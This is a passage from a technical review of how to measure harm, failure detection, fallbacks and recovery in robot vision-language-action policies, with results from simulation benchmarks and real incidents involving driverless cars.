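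The two groups' rules can also give different results for the same episode. A blow of 250 newtons lasting a twentieth of a second breaks only Fan and colleagues' limit, while a push of 150 newtons lasting half a second breaks only Suh and colleagues'. A tester has reason to record both, because a blow may crack a jar and a long push may trap a hand. The choice of rule has a large effect on the results. When Fan and colleagues recounted their data and ignored any force above 200 newtons that lasted only one time step, the number of force violations on LIBERO fell by 64 per cent.

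The reported rate of displacement depends just as much on the threshold. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which the robot picks up a bowl from various places, Fan and colleagues found that π0.5 moved a neighbouring object by at least 5 millimetres in 23.5 per cent of episodes. Suh and colleagues tested their own versions of π0.5 on the same tasks with working cameras and found that they moved an object by more than 2 centimetres in 1 to 4 per cent of episodes. The threshold probably explains most of the gap, though differences in training may explain part of it.

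Some of the force figures are doubtful whatever limit the tester sets. Both groups use simulators based on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes contact once per time step, which smooths out brief impacts. Suh and colleagues also miss any peak that falls between two of their samples.

### Black pictures and frozen pictures

Suh and colleagues tested π0.5 and GR00T to find out whether camera faults that lower the success rate by similar amounts also cause similar harm. In some episodes they blacked out one camera's image, and in others they froze it. The fault affected either the scene camera or the wrist camera, and it began either at the start of the episode or shortly after the gripper closed. They also trained a version of each model without proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. The harm figures come from 150 episodes per condition, covering the ten LIBERO-Spatial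 tasks with 15 starting arrangements each.

These are the results for π0.5 with proprioception and a fault from the start, as percentages of episodes:

| Condition | Success | Displaced object | Sustained force | Excess joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras working | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
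| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

The robot rarely succeeds with either wrist-camera fault, but it does more harm when the picture is frozen than when it is black. It displaced an object in 64 of 150 episodes with a frozen picture and in 8 of 150 with a black one. It also touched things it should not have touched in 19.5 per cent of time steps with the frozen picture, compared with 1.4 per cent with the black one.

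Episode length cannot account for this difference. Failed episodes last longer than successful ones, which gives the robot more time to knock things over, but 118 of the episodes with a black wrist picture also failed, and at most 8 of those involved a displaced object. The average size of the movement commands was almost the same under both wrist-camera faults, so the black picture did not simply make the arm keep still.

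The direction of the commands is more revealing. With a frozen wrist picture, the commands in the first second point almost exactly where they would with a working camera. Between about two and a half and four seconds, the two directions are almost unrelated. This is probably because the frozen picture doesn't show the results of the arm's movements, so the policy keeps correcting an error that the arm has already corrected. Suh and colleagues attribute the change to the picture becoming increasingly out of date, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not isolate the mechanism.

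GR00T behaved similarly. When the wrist camera was faulty from the start, GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3 per cent of episodes if the picture was black and in 82 per cent if it was frozen.

The effect of a frozen camera depends considerably on when it freezes. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still succeeded in 69.3 per cent of episodes and displaced an object in 5.3 per cent. By then it had finished the part of the task that depends most on seeing the fingers and the bowl.

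A black picture is worse than a frozen one in some respects. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, both models dropped the object more often with a black picture. π0.5 dropped it in 4 per cent of episodes, against 2 with a frozen picture, and GR00T in 6.7 per cent, against 4. These differences are small enough to be chance. They are much larger in the versions without proprioception, at 28.7 per cent against 6.7 for π0.5 and 42.7 against 6.7 for GR00T. A policy with neither a picture of its fingers nor a reading of how far they have closed seems unable to track whether it is holding anything. When the scene camera failed, the versions with proprioception dropped the object more often with a frozen picture than with a black one.

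Proprioception does not reduce every kind of harm. When the wrist camera's picture was frozen from the start, π0.5 displaced objects in 42.7 per cent of episodes with proprioception and 37.3 per cent without it.

Suh and colleagues then tried two remedies, both of which sometimes increased harm as well as success. One replaces the faulty camera's input, inside the network, with an average computed from normal training pictures. When the scene camera was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent but doubled the share of episodes with a displaced object, from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent. (The harm figures for both remedies cover only the first 105 steps of an episode, so they do not match the table.) Suh and colleagues suggest that a black picture can make the policy move less, whereas the policy may respond to the average as it would to a real view. The remedy still displaced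 fewer objects per completed task, so whether it was an improvement depends on how an evaluator weighs harm against success. With frozen pictures there was no such conflict, because the same remedy reduced contact, displacement and excess speed.

The other remedy blacks out one camera in a fifth of the training examples. When the scene camera froze, it raised π0.5's success rate from 2.7 to 53 per cent and cut the share of episodes with displaced objects from 25.3 to 6 per cent. When the wrist camera froze in the version without proprioception, training with black wrist pictures cut the share of time steps in which the arm exceeded its speed limits from 2.93 to 0.39 per cent, but raised the share with unintended contact from 5.9 to 10 per cent.

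The last test used a real WidowX arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. π0.5 with proprioception succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene picture, five with a frozen one, and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene picture, the arm touched something it should not have, which never happened with working cameras. Ten trials per condition are too few to estimate how common this is, and an operator judged the contact by eye, but the trials do confirm that a real robot can make unintended contact in a successful episode. In simulation, frozen pictures also tended to drive joints towards their limits, but the real trials did not consistently reproduce this.

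### Harm in successful episodes

Robots also do harm when nothing is wrong with their cameras. Fan and colleagues measured how often by recording forces and positions while 24 policies attempted the ordinary tasks in two benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 (a set of simulated kitchen tasks). They checked up to eight limits in each episode and counted the episode as unsafe if the robot broke any of them. They did not apply a limit if the task required the robot to break it, as when it must tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

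Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO succeeded in more than 90 per cent of episodes, but each of them broke a limit in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. In the kitchens, between 38 and 56 per cent of each policy's successes were unsafe. The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9 per cent of its tasks, but it broke a limit in almost half of its successes and ranked sixth of nine for safety.

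The kitchen policies that succeeded more often were little safer. Among five that Fan and colleagues tested under the same conditions, success ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 per cent. Across both benchmarks, robots broke a limit in 58 per cent of failed episodes and 22 per cent of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark that classifies episodes by both success and safety, reports a similar pattern, with weaker models failing more dangerously.

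The share of episodes that are both successful and unsafe is a poor way to rank policies, because a policy can lower it by failing more often. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest share on LIBERO, 10.8 per cent, mainly because it completes only 69.4 per cent of the tasks. Dividing the number of unsafe successes by the number of all successes removes this advantage but still leaves out harm in failed episodes, so an evaluator needs all four categories in *ForesightSafety-VLA*.

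Counting unsafe episodes also treats a contact of 201 newtons like one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore add a severity index. For each broken limit they calculate

d = min(1, excess / (severe level − limit)),

where the excess is the amount by which the robot went over the limit. For contact force the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, so a force of 201 newtons gives 0.005, 300 gives 0.5, and anything from 400 upwards gives 1. An episode scores its highest d, or 0 if the robot broke no limit, and a policy scores the average over its episodes. The index can reverse a ranking. In the kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3 per cent of episodes, but the worst severity score of the nine policies.

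The index puts newtons, degrees and millimetres on one scale, so a knock of 400 newtons, a cup tilted by 30 degrees and a plate pushed 10 millimetres all score 1. Fan and colleagues warn against reading these as equal amounts of harm. The index also counts only the worst moment, so ten equally hard knocks score the same as one. *ForesightSafety-VLA* instead adds up penalties for violations over the whole episode and measures how long the robot is exposed to risk.

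It is hard to say how unsafe these policies are, because the share of successes counted as unsafe depends heavily on the force limit. On average, 71.1 per cent of successes in the kitchens are unsafe with a limit of 100 newtons, 45.9 per cent with 200, and 25.5 per cent with 500. Fan and colleagues argue that the ranking of policies is more stable than these percentages, and on average it is. But when they raised the limit to 500 newtons, another policy overtook or tied the safest one in all five groups of tasks.

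When moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful episode, so either the task can't be done gently or the limit is wrong for it. On other tasks, a policy can clearly do better. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful π0.5 episodes that began identically, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. On LIBERO-Spatial, the share of safe episodes rose from 85 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell only from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. In their small test on a real SO-101 arm, 4 of 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

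A measure of harm shouldn't count every contact. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, point out that a robot fetching something from a bed may touch the mattress, and that in a crowded cupboard it may have to push things aside. They prefer to count consequences, such as a dropped plate or a bottle carried on its side. Their tests use BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated set of household chores that gives partial marks for the share of sub-goals met at the end, so a robot that drops a food mixer and then puts it in the right cupboard loses no marks.

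Under the safety-adjusted score, a robot gets no point for a sub-goal if it dropped or mishandled a delicate object on the way, or left an upright object tilted by more than 30 degrees. Suppose a robot has to put three appliances in a cupboard and close the door. It puts all three inside but drops one in the process, and it leaves the door open. Its original score is 3/4, and its adjusted score is 2/4.

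Rasouli and colleagues reran the two best policies from a 2025 competition on 20 chores. Adjusting for safety violations lowered the winner's average score only from 0.256 to 0.239. The robot failed at most sub-goals, and a sub-goal that scores zero cannot lose more points, so the small drop does not show that the robot was careful. When the runner-up cooked bacon, it averaged 4.8 safety violations involving the objects it was supposed to handle, but its score stayed at 0.057, so the number of violations is more informative here.

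Another score adds marks for leaving certain objects undisturbed, such as a chopping board. If the board falls or moves more than 10 centimetres, the robot loses that mark. This score counts harm to other objects, but it also rewards doing nothing. For cooking cabbage, these marks make up 56 per cent of the total, so a robot that never moved would score 0.556. The winning policy scored 0.389 because it met none of the original sub-goals and disturbed some of the other objects.

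### Probability times severity

All these measures describe harm that has already happened, but a robot choosing a route needs to estimate the harm a failure would cause. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) assume that some failures are inevitable and ask how bad each would be at a given moment.

They divide the robot into parts that can do harm: its body, the object it carries, and the contents of that object. Take one part r and one thing e in the surroundings, which may be a person. If a failure F happens while the robot is in state x, there is some probability P(x, e, r | F) that r harms e. Multiplying it by a severity S(e, r) gives the expected harm from that pair. Adding up all the pairs gives the impact of a failure in state x:

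I(x) = Σᵣ Σₑ P(x, e, r | F) · S(e, r).

The sum is valid even if the accidents are connected, as when one falling mug both scalds a person and ruins a laptop, as long as it makes sense to add their severities.

A route is a series of states x₁, x₂, … and the planner looks for the one that minimises

Σₜ [V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w · I(xₜ)],

where V is the cost of moving from one state to the next and w sets how much the planner cares about harm relative to efficiency. The probability of a failure does not appear in the formula. That is reasonable if a failure is equally likely at every moment, because w can then absorb it. If the robot is more likely to lose its grip on a sharp turn, the formula will underrate the danger of a route with many turns.

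Nguyen and colleagues point out that hot coffee and iced water are equally easy to spill but not equally dangerous. Suppose a robot can carry a full mug close to either a seated person or a laptop. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Accident | Severity with coffee | Severity with water | Probability, route near the person | Probability, route near the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink reaches the person | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
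| Drink reaches the laptop | 6 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mug hits the person | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With coffee, the route near the person has an impact of 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.0, and the route near the laptop has 0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5. With water, the impact is 1.4 near the person and 3.05 near the laptop. If both routes are equally long, the robot should carry coffee past the laptop and water past the person.

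The answer depends on the chosen severities. If someone had rated a scald at 5 instead of 10, the impact would be 3.0 near the person and 3.25 near the laptop, and the robot would carry hot coffee past the person. In their own test, Nguyen and colleagues assigned severities of 10 to red objects and 2 to white ones beforehand. They suggest that vision-language models could estimate fragility and material from pictures. That might help a robot recognise a vase, but someone would still have to decide how severe breaking it is compared with burning a person.

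The probabilities are rough too. The program draws a box around the robot part and another around the object at risk, then divides the area where they overlap, as seen from above, by the area of the smaller box. An object above the part gets a probability of zero. A glass just outside the part's box also gets zero, although a dropped tin could roll into the glass.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the estimates on four routes for a simulated arm that carries one block to another. They ran each route 60 times with a 25 per cent chance of a drop, so each observed figure is based on about 15 drops.

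| Route | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest route (4) and the most harmful one (2). It rated routes 1 and 3 as about equally harmful, but route 1 turned out roughly eight times worse. More seriously, a planner minimising the total would choose route 2, the most harmful of the four, even though route 3 has almost the same total and did far less damage. Nguyen and colleagues say the observations generally agree with the predictions, which is a generous reading given only four routes and so few drops.

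Better probabilities could come from causing failures on purpose and counting the results. Nguyen and colleagues built FailBench, a simulator based on MuJoCo, for this purpose. Its fault injector alters the simulated machine itself, by changing the strength of a motor, the range of a joint or the reading from a sensor, while the robot is carrying out a task. Their list has 19 types of failure in four groups:

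- Actuators: for example, a joint that shuts down completely, works loose or sticks.
- Sensors: for example, readings that become noisy, drift or drop out.
- Gripper: for example, fingers that weaken or lock in place.
- Power: for example, a falling voltage or a complete loss of power.

The tester chooses when the failure starts, which joints it affects, how bad it is on a four-step scale from minor to critical, and whether it is temporary. FailBench records where the robot makes contact and with how much force. Nguyen and colleagues have so far tested the impact formula only on dropped objects. This is the simplest case, because the object's motion no longer depends on what the robot does next. A robot running a learned policy keeps moving when its camera freezes, and the probabilities of harm have to come from tests like those of Suh and colleagues.

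### When stopping does harm

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no response is safe in every situation, not even an immediate stop. According to the survey, stopping can be dangerous when the robot is balancing, bearing a load, or in physical contact with something or someone.

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its position, so if its joints lock in mid-step, it may topple onto whatever is beside it. Cutting power to the motors of an arm holding a heavy pot may make the arm sag or let go. If the arm holds its position instead, the pot stays where it was, perhaps over a child. A robot helping a patient to stand cannot simply go limp. One that has pinned somebody's hand against a table has to do more than hold still, because that would keep up the pressure.

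"Stopping" therefore covers several different commands, including cutting the power, locking the joints and holding the present force. In one FailBench simulation, for example, the shoulder joint shuts down completely and the arm collapses onto the table. The survey recommends moving to the state with the least risk for the task, which might mean lowering the pot before switching off.

Driverless cars have faced this problem on public roads. Stopping in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so after some collisions a driverless car may pull over. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in a recall report the following month that its car braked hard but still hit her. The car's software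 then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her forward. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's permits, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour.

The car would have done better to stay where it was, even though it would have blocked the lane. Pulling over might have been sensible after a real side impact with nobody under the car. The same manoeuvre can limit harm in one situation and cause it in another, so a tester cannot assign a harm score to "stopped" or "pulled over" without recording the state of the robot and of anyone near it.

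The Cruise car had also stopped before it pulled over, so a test that ended at the first standstill would have recorded the collision and missed the dragging. Tests of robot arms therefore need to keep recording contact and force after the fallback begins, until someone takes over or the robot puts down what it was holding.

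## Whether the robot notices trouble, and whether it stops, asks for help or recovers

A robot whose wrist camera has frozen can stop, ask for help or try again only if a failure detector flags the fault in time. The detector runs alongside the policy, produces a score at each step and issues a warning when the score passes a threshold. A separate rule then determines whether the robot stops, asks for help or changes its movement.

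### How a detector computes its score

Detectors differ mainly in their raw material, which can be the policy's internal activity, its commands or the camera pictures.

Before a VLA outputs a command, it turns the pictures and the instruction into long lists of numbers inside the network, called activations. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small model on activations from successful and failed episodes to estimate the likelihood that the task will fail. The detector has to work on tasks outside its training data, since an owner can't wait for the robot to fail at every new task. Tests with three policies (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST), in simulation and on real robots, suggest that it can, because the activations that go with failure look similar across tasks.

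Commands are easier to access than activations. Many policies predict a chunk of future commands, carry out the first few and then predict a new chunk from new images, so consecutive chunks overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, a detector from 2024, as part of a larger set of tools. Sentinel checks whether the overlapping parts agree. If they keep disagreeing, the policy is behaving erratically. A policy that steadily repeats the wrong movement would pass this check, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check from the images whether the task is progressing. Neither check needs recordings of past failures.

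Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots*, propose simpler scores. If a command has D components (usually seven, for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper), the simplest one averages the change in each component since the previous step:

u(t) = (1/D) Σ |a(t) − a(t−1)|.

A fast, smooth movement also scores high on this measure. A second version uses the size of a(t) − 2a(t−1) + a(t−2), which is how much the change in the command differs from one step to the next. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 scores 0 on it, while 1, 2, 1, 2 scores 2 at each step, although both sequences move by 1 each time. Another score is the standard deviation of the policy's commands when it is run several times on the same input.

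Valle and colleagues compared their scores with experts' ratings of 908 successful episodes, and several of the scores correlated moderately or strongly with the ratings. They also found that π0 often did its tasks badly while its scores indicated high confidence. A detector that relies on hesitation will miss these failures.

The other approach looks for unfamiliar input. FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns its score from successful episodes alone, because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. One of its candidate scores uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to match the first one's output on data from successful episodes. The score is the size of the second network's error, which is larger on unfamiliar data.

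However, Mahato and Ren (2026) point out in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that an unusual image may be harmless and a familiar one may come just before a failure. For example, a harmless new tablecloth could set off a novelty detector, while a jar slipping out of view of both cameras might not.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed episode a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

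Suppose three failed episodes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four successful ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The failed episode has the higher score in 10 of the 12 failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three failures and interrupts one of the four successes. With a threshold of 0.8, it interrupts no successes but catches only one failure. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

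The AUROC also doesn't measure how early a warning comes. Failed episodes usually run until the time limit, so a timer that gave a warning once an episode had outlasted every normal success would catch nearly all of them with hardly any false alarms. Those warnings would be useless because they would come well after the failure. Testers therefore have to report the detection time (when the first warning occurs) and preferably also the lead time between that warning and the failure. FAIL-Detect passes a basic test of timing, because its average best detection time was shorter than the length of a successful episode.

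Its accuracy was more modest: the best balanced accuracy among FAIL-Detect's candidate scores averaged about 76 per cent in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector catches and the share of successes that it leaves alone. Suppose both shares are 76 per cent and the robot fails in 50 of 1,000 episodes. The detector then catches 38 failures and interrupts 228 successes, so only one warning in seven is right. With the same detector, an even smaller share of warnings would be right if the policy failed less often.

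How many false alarms an owner will tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. A half-second pause may be acceptable once per task, but a phone call to an operator isn't. The number of false alarms per clean episode is therefore at least as informative as the AUROC.

### Setting the threshold from past successes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold so as to limit false alarms. SAFE and FAIL-Detect both use it. The simplest version has four steps:

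1. Run the policy under normal conditions and collect n successful episodes.
2. Record the highest score in each episode.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, such as 10 per cent.
4. Sort the n highest scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 50 episodes and an α of 10 per cent, k is 45.9, which rounds up to 46. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores. If a new successful episode arises in the same way as the 50 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, just under 10 per cent. FAIL-Detect varies the threshold over the episode, so that a score that is normal during a grasp can still count as suspicious while the arm is moving through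 empty space.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping old and new episodes would not change the probabilities. Abnormal conditions violate this. If dim light raises every score above the threshold but the policy would still complete 70 per cent of its tasks, the detector will interrupt all the episodes that would have succeeded, whatever α the engineer chose. Recalibrating in dim light would fix that case, but only if somebody had anticipated the dim light. A tester can measure the problem by counting false alarms in successful episodes under both perturbed and clean conditions.

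The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that scored episodes at random would satisfy it but catch only about 10 per cent of failures.

### A detector that ranks well and warns too often

Mahato and Ren's experiment shows that a failure detector can have a good AUROC and still fall far short of giving a usable warning. They ran OpenVLA on five of LIBERO's long tasks, with 100 episodes on clean pictures and 100 with a black rectangle over part of the picture. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. They recorded the activations at one point in the network at every step, then fitted a probe, a simple weighted sum of those activations, to pick out the steps shortly before a failure.

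Mahato and Ren's best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972, which means that within failed episodes, it scored a step from the last 15 before the failure higher than an earlier step about 97 per cent of the time. The test did not compare failed episodes with successful ones, and Mahato and Ren acknowledge that a probe could do well on it by responding to how far the task has progressed. The test episodes also repeated the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the episodes used to fit the probe. When they tested the probe on a different perturbation, a shifted picture, the AUROC dropped to 0.689.

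For comparison, they scored each step by jittering the picture slightly and measuring how much the resulting commands disagreed. This had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. It may still help detect failing episodes, since commands that disagree throughout such an episode could flag it without helping to rank its steps.

On clean pictures, the same probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Much of this follows from the threshold, which was the 95th percentile of the step scores in those clean runs, so 5 per cent of clean steps exceed it however good the probe is. In an episode of 500 steps, that is about 25 steps, which produce three or four warnings if they fall into three or four clusters. A conformal threshold based on each episode's highest score would be stricter and give fewer false alarms, but it would miss more failures.

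Some of the warnings may have been right, because "clean" describes only the picture, and 43 of the 100 clean episodes in the main test failed. The count does not separate warnings in failed episodes from warnings in successful ones. It also comes from the runs used to set the threshold, so it could differ on new episodes.

They also report no failures in 100 episodes when they shifted the colours of the picture, so there were no failures to detect. This is hard to explain, because OpenVLA failed 43 times with the right colours. The conditions may have differed in some other way.

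Even a perfect version of this probe would leave little time for a response. At 20 control steps a second, a common rate in simulation, 15 steps last three quarters of a second, which is enough for an automatic stop but not for a person who is looking away to respond. The true margin may be shorter still, because the task may already be beyond saving by the time at which Mahato and Ren's software dates the failure. The software dates a failure from a drop, a wrong object, a lack of progress over 25 steps or, if it finds none of these, the time limit.

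### Success, fallback and error

Once a robot has a fallback, each episode ends in success, the fallback or an error, where an error is any other outcome. The error rate is the share of all episodes that end in error. The share of tasks attempted is the share of episodes that end in success or error.

A robot can always lower its error rate by attempting less. Suppose that in 100 tasks one robot has 70 successes, 5 fallbacks and 25 errors, while another has 60 successes, 35 fallbacks and 5 errors. The second makes 20 fewer errors but also has 10 fewer successes. Which robot is better depends on how harmful an error is, but a robot with both more successes and fewer errors than another is better regardless.

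In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a number between 0 and 1, for a fallback. They tested the method on language models and on a small network that moves through simulated mazes, not on robots. An attempt that would succeed with probability p has an expected reward of p, so attempting is better than falling back only when p is greater than c. If c is 0.8, the model should attempt only what it would get right more than 80 per cent of the time.

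Standard training on this reward can fail completely. In the maze, the network could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or retreat to a safe square that was much easier to reach. With c at 0.3 or more, it soon retreated every time, probably because an untrained network rarely reaches the goal, so retreating earns more reward at first. As the network tries for the goal less often, it gets less of the training signal that could teach it to try again. With c at 0.1, the network almost entirely stopped retreating.

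Arora and colleagues therefore replace the expected reward with

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)).

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps up the pressure to attempt the task.

This changes the rule for when to attempt a task, as well as the training. If the model can't tell which of its attempts will succeed, and p is its chance of success, the formula is highest when it attempts the task with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p), or always if p is at least c. With c at 0.8 and a task it would complete one time in ten, it should still try 22 per cent of the time, whereas under the original reward it should never try. The probability of an error on any one task then stays at or below 1 − c. Occasional attempts that will probably fail may be tolerable on a mathematics problem, but an engineer might not want a robot to make them with a pan of hot oil.

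On problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, raising c from 0 to 0.8 cut the model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model answered every problem with c at 0, then with c at 0.8 it got about 18 per cent right and 9 per cent wrong, and declined the rest.

In Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, a game counted as a fallback if the player survived all 12 turns without finishing the board. The figures are percentages of games.

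| Training | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 67.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| New formula, c = 0.25 | 66.0 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| New formula, c = 0.5 | 77.4 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| New formula, c = 0.75 | 73.6 | 20.8 | 5.6 |
| Standard method, c = 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The system in the last row has the lowest error rate but is useless, so an error rate is informative only alongside the share of tasks attempted. The third row is more surprising, because the model made fewer errors and also succeeded more often. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution kept it in positions from which it could still win. The model with no reward for fallbacks hit most of its mines late in the game, when gambling was its only chance of a reward. A robot rewarded only for success within a time limit has the same incentive to gamble near the end.

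A single fixed value of c is too crude for robots, because a fallback such as stopping can itself do harm in some situations. It is also hard to know whether a fallback was necessary. In simulation, a tester can find out by repeatedly restarting the episode from the moment of the fallback, letting the policy carry on, and counting how often it succeeds.

### Asking for help and refusing

A robot that asks for help hands part of the task to a person, so its success rate should be reported with its help rate, the share of tasks in which it asks. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Allen Ren and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, an early method for controlling the trade-off between the two. In KnowNo, a language model lists possible next steps and gives each one a probability. Steps with probabilities below a threshold set by conformal prediction are then removed. The robot goes ahead if one step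 remains and asks for help if several do. For example, if it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which one to use.

Lowering the threshold keeps the right option more often, but it also leaves more options, so the robot asks more questions. As with failure detectors, the guaranteed rate holds only if new situations resemble those used for calibration. KnowNo deals only with uncertainty about what to do next, so it would not detect that the bowl is slipping.

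Some instructions can't be carried out, such as "put the blue cup on the plate" when there is no blue cup, and the best result is a refusal. A policy that guesses the task from the picture, as some policies seem to on LIBERO, may carry out whatever task it learned for that scene. Wen-Han Hsieh and colleagues trained a VLA to respond to such requests in words, for example by suggesting another object (*Do What?*, 2025).

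A fair test includes possible and impossible instructions for the same scene and reports the refusal rate for each, because a robot that refuses everything would score perfectly on the impossible ones. Arora and colleagues ran a similar test of their mathematics model on AbstentionBench, a set of questions from other fields, many of which have no answer. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's refusals that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions that it refused. The score rose from 0.472 with c at 0.2 to 0.677 with c at 0.8, so the model's caution carried over to new subjects, at least for text.

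Help rates measured in separate test episodes can badly underestimate the demand for help when one problem affects many robots at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and driverless taxis operated by Waymo stopped in the streets. Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. It reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike, and the backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and afterwards began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

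The trouble was the number of requests at once, though each may have been reasonable on its own. To use invented figures, if 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once every five hours, and an answer takes a minute, they keep between three and four operators busy. If a power cut makes each vehicle ask every ten minutes, they need 100 operators. A company that staffs for the average will have a queue within minutes, and each vehicle in the queue may be blocking a lane. A test of a fleet should therefore apply one fault to all the robots at once and measure how long the slowest reply takes.

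### Recovering without help

The recovery rate shows how often a robot puts things right by itself. It is

recoveries / recovery opportunities,

where an opportunity is a failure partway through an episode, such as a missed grasp, and a recovery means that the robot gets back to a valid state and continues the task.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* measured it on a cheap real arm with imprecise motors. Four policies each made 20 attempts at four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. ACT is an imitation-learning policy without language pretraining, and the other three are VLAs. The last column is a recalculation that counts every failed episode as a missed opportunity.

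| Policy | Successes in 80 episodes | Opportunities | Recoveries | Recovery rate | Rate counting all failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 31 | 2 | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 31 | 1 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 39 | 8 | 20.5% | 17.0% |
| π0.5 | 45 | 26 | 8 | 30.8% | 18.6% |

The benchmark defines recovery opportunities as all the failure events in the evaluation, but ACT failed in 53 episodes and has only 31 opportunities. Perhaps the evaluators left out failures that looked hopeless, which would be sensible but would make the recovery rate depend on their judgement. π0.5 and Wall-X each recovered eight times, and π0.5's lead in recovery rate almost disappears if every failed episode counts as an opportunity. With so few recoveries, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

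The two policies relied on recovery most when packing snacks. Six of π0.5's 11 successes in this task came after a recovery, as did five of Wall-X's six.

The benchmark also offers some evidence on whether the policies detect their own mistakes. It labels a failure a "state mismatch" if the policy carries on as though an earlier step had worked, for instance by moving an empty gripper to the box. This happened in 98 per cent of ACT's failed episodes, 70 per cent of SmolVLA's, 62 per cent of Wall-X's and 46 per cent of π0.5's. The two policies with the lowest mismatch rates also recovered most often, as one would expect if a robot has to detect a missed grasp before it can correct it. But all four got stuck repeating movements in more than 90 per cent of their failures, so detecting the mistake was often not enough.

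### When the fault lasts

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tested recovery from a temporary fault. They locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy try to finish the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy succeeded.

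In Jo and colleagues' explanation, the policy keeps sending commands as if the arm were healthy, but the locked joint makes the arm move differently. Each error changes the camera image and therefore the next command. By the time the joint comes free, the arm may be in a position unlike any in the training data. A repeat of the test would need to allow the same time after every release, because having less time left would also lower the robot's success rate.

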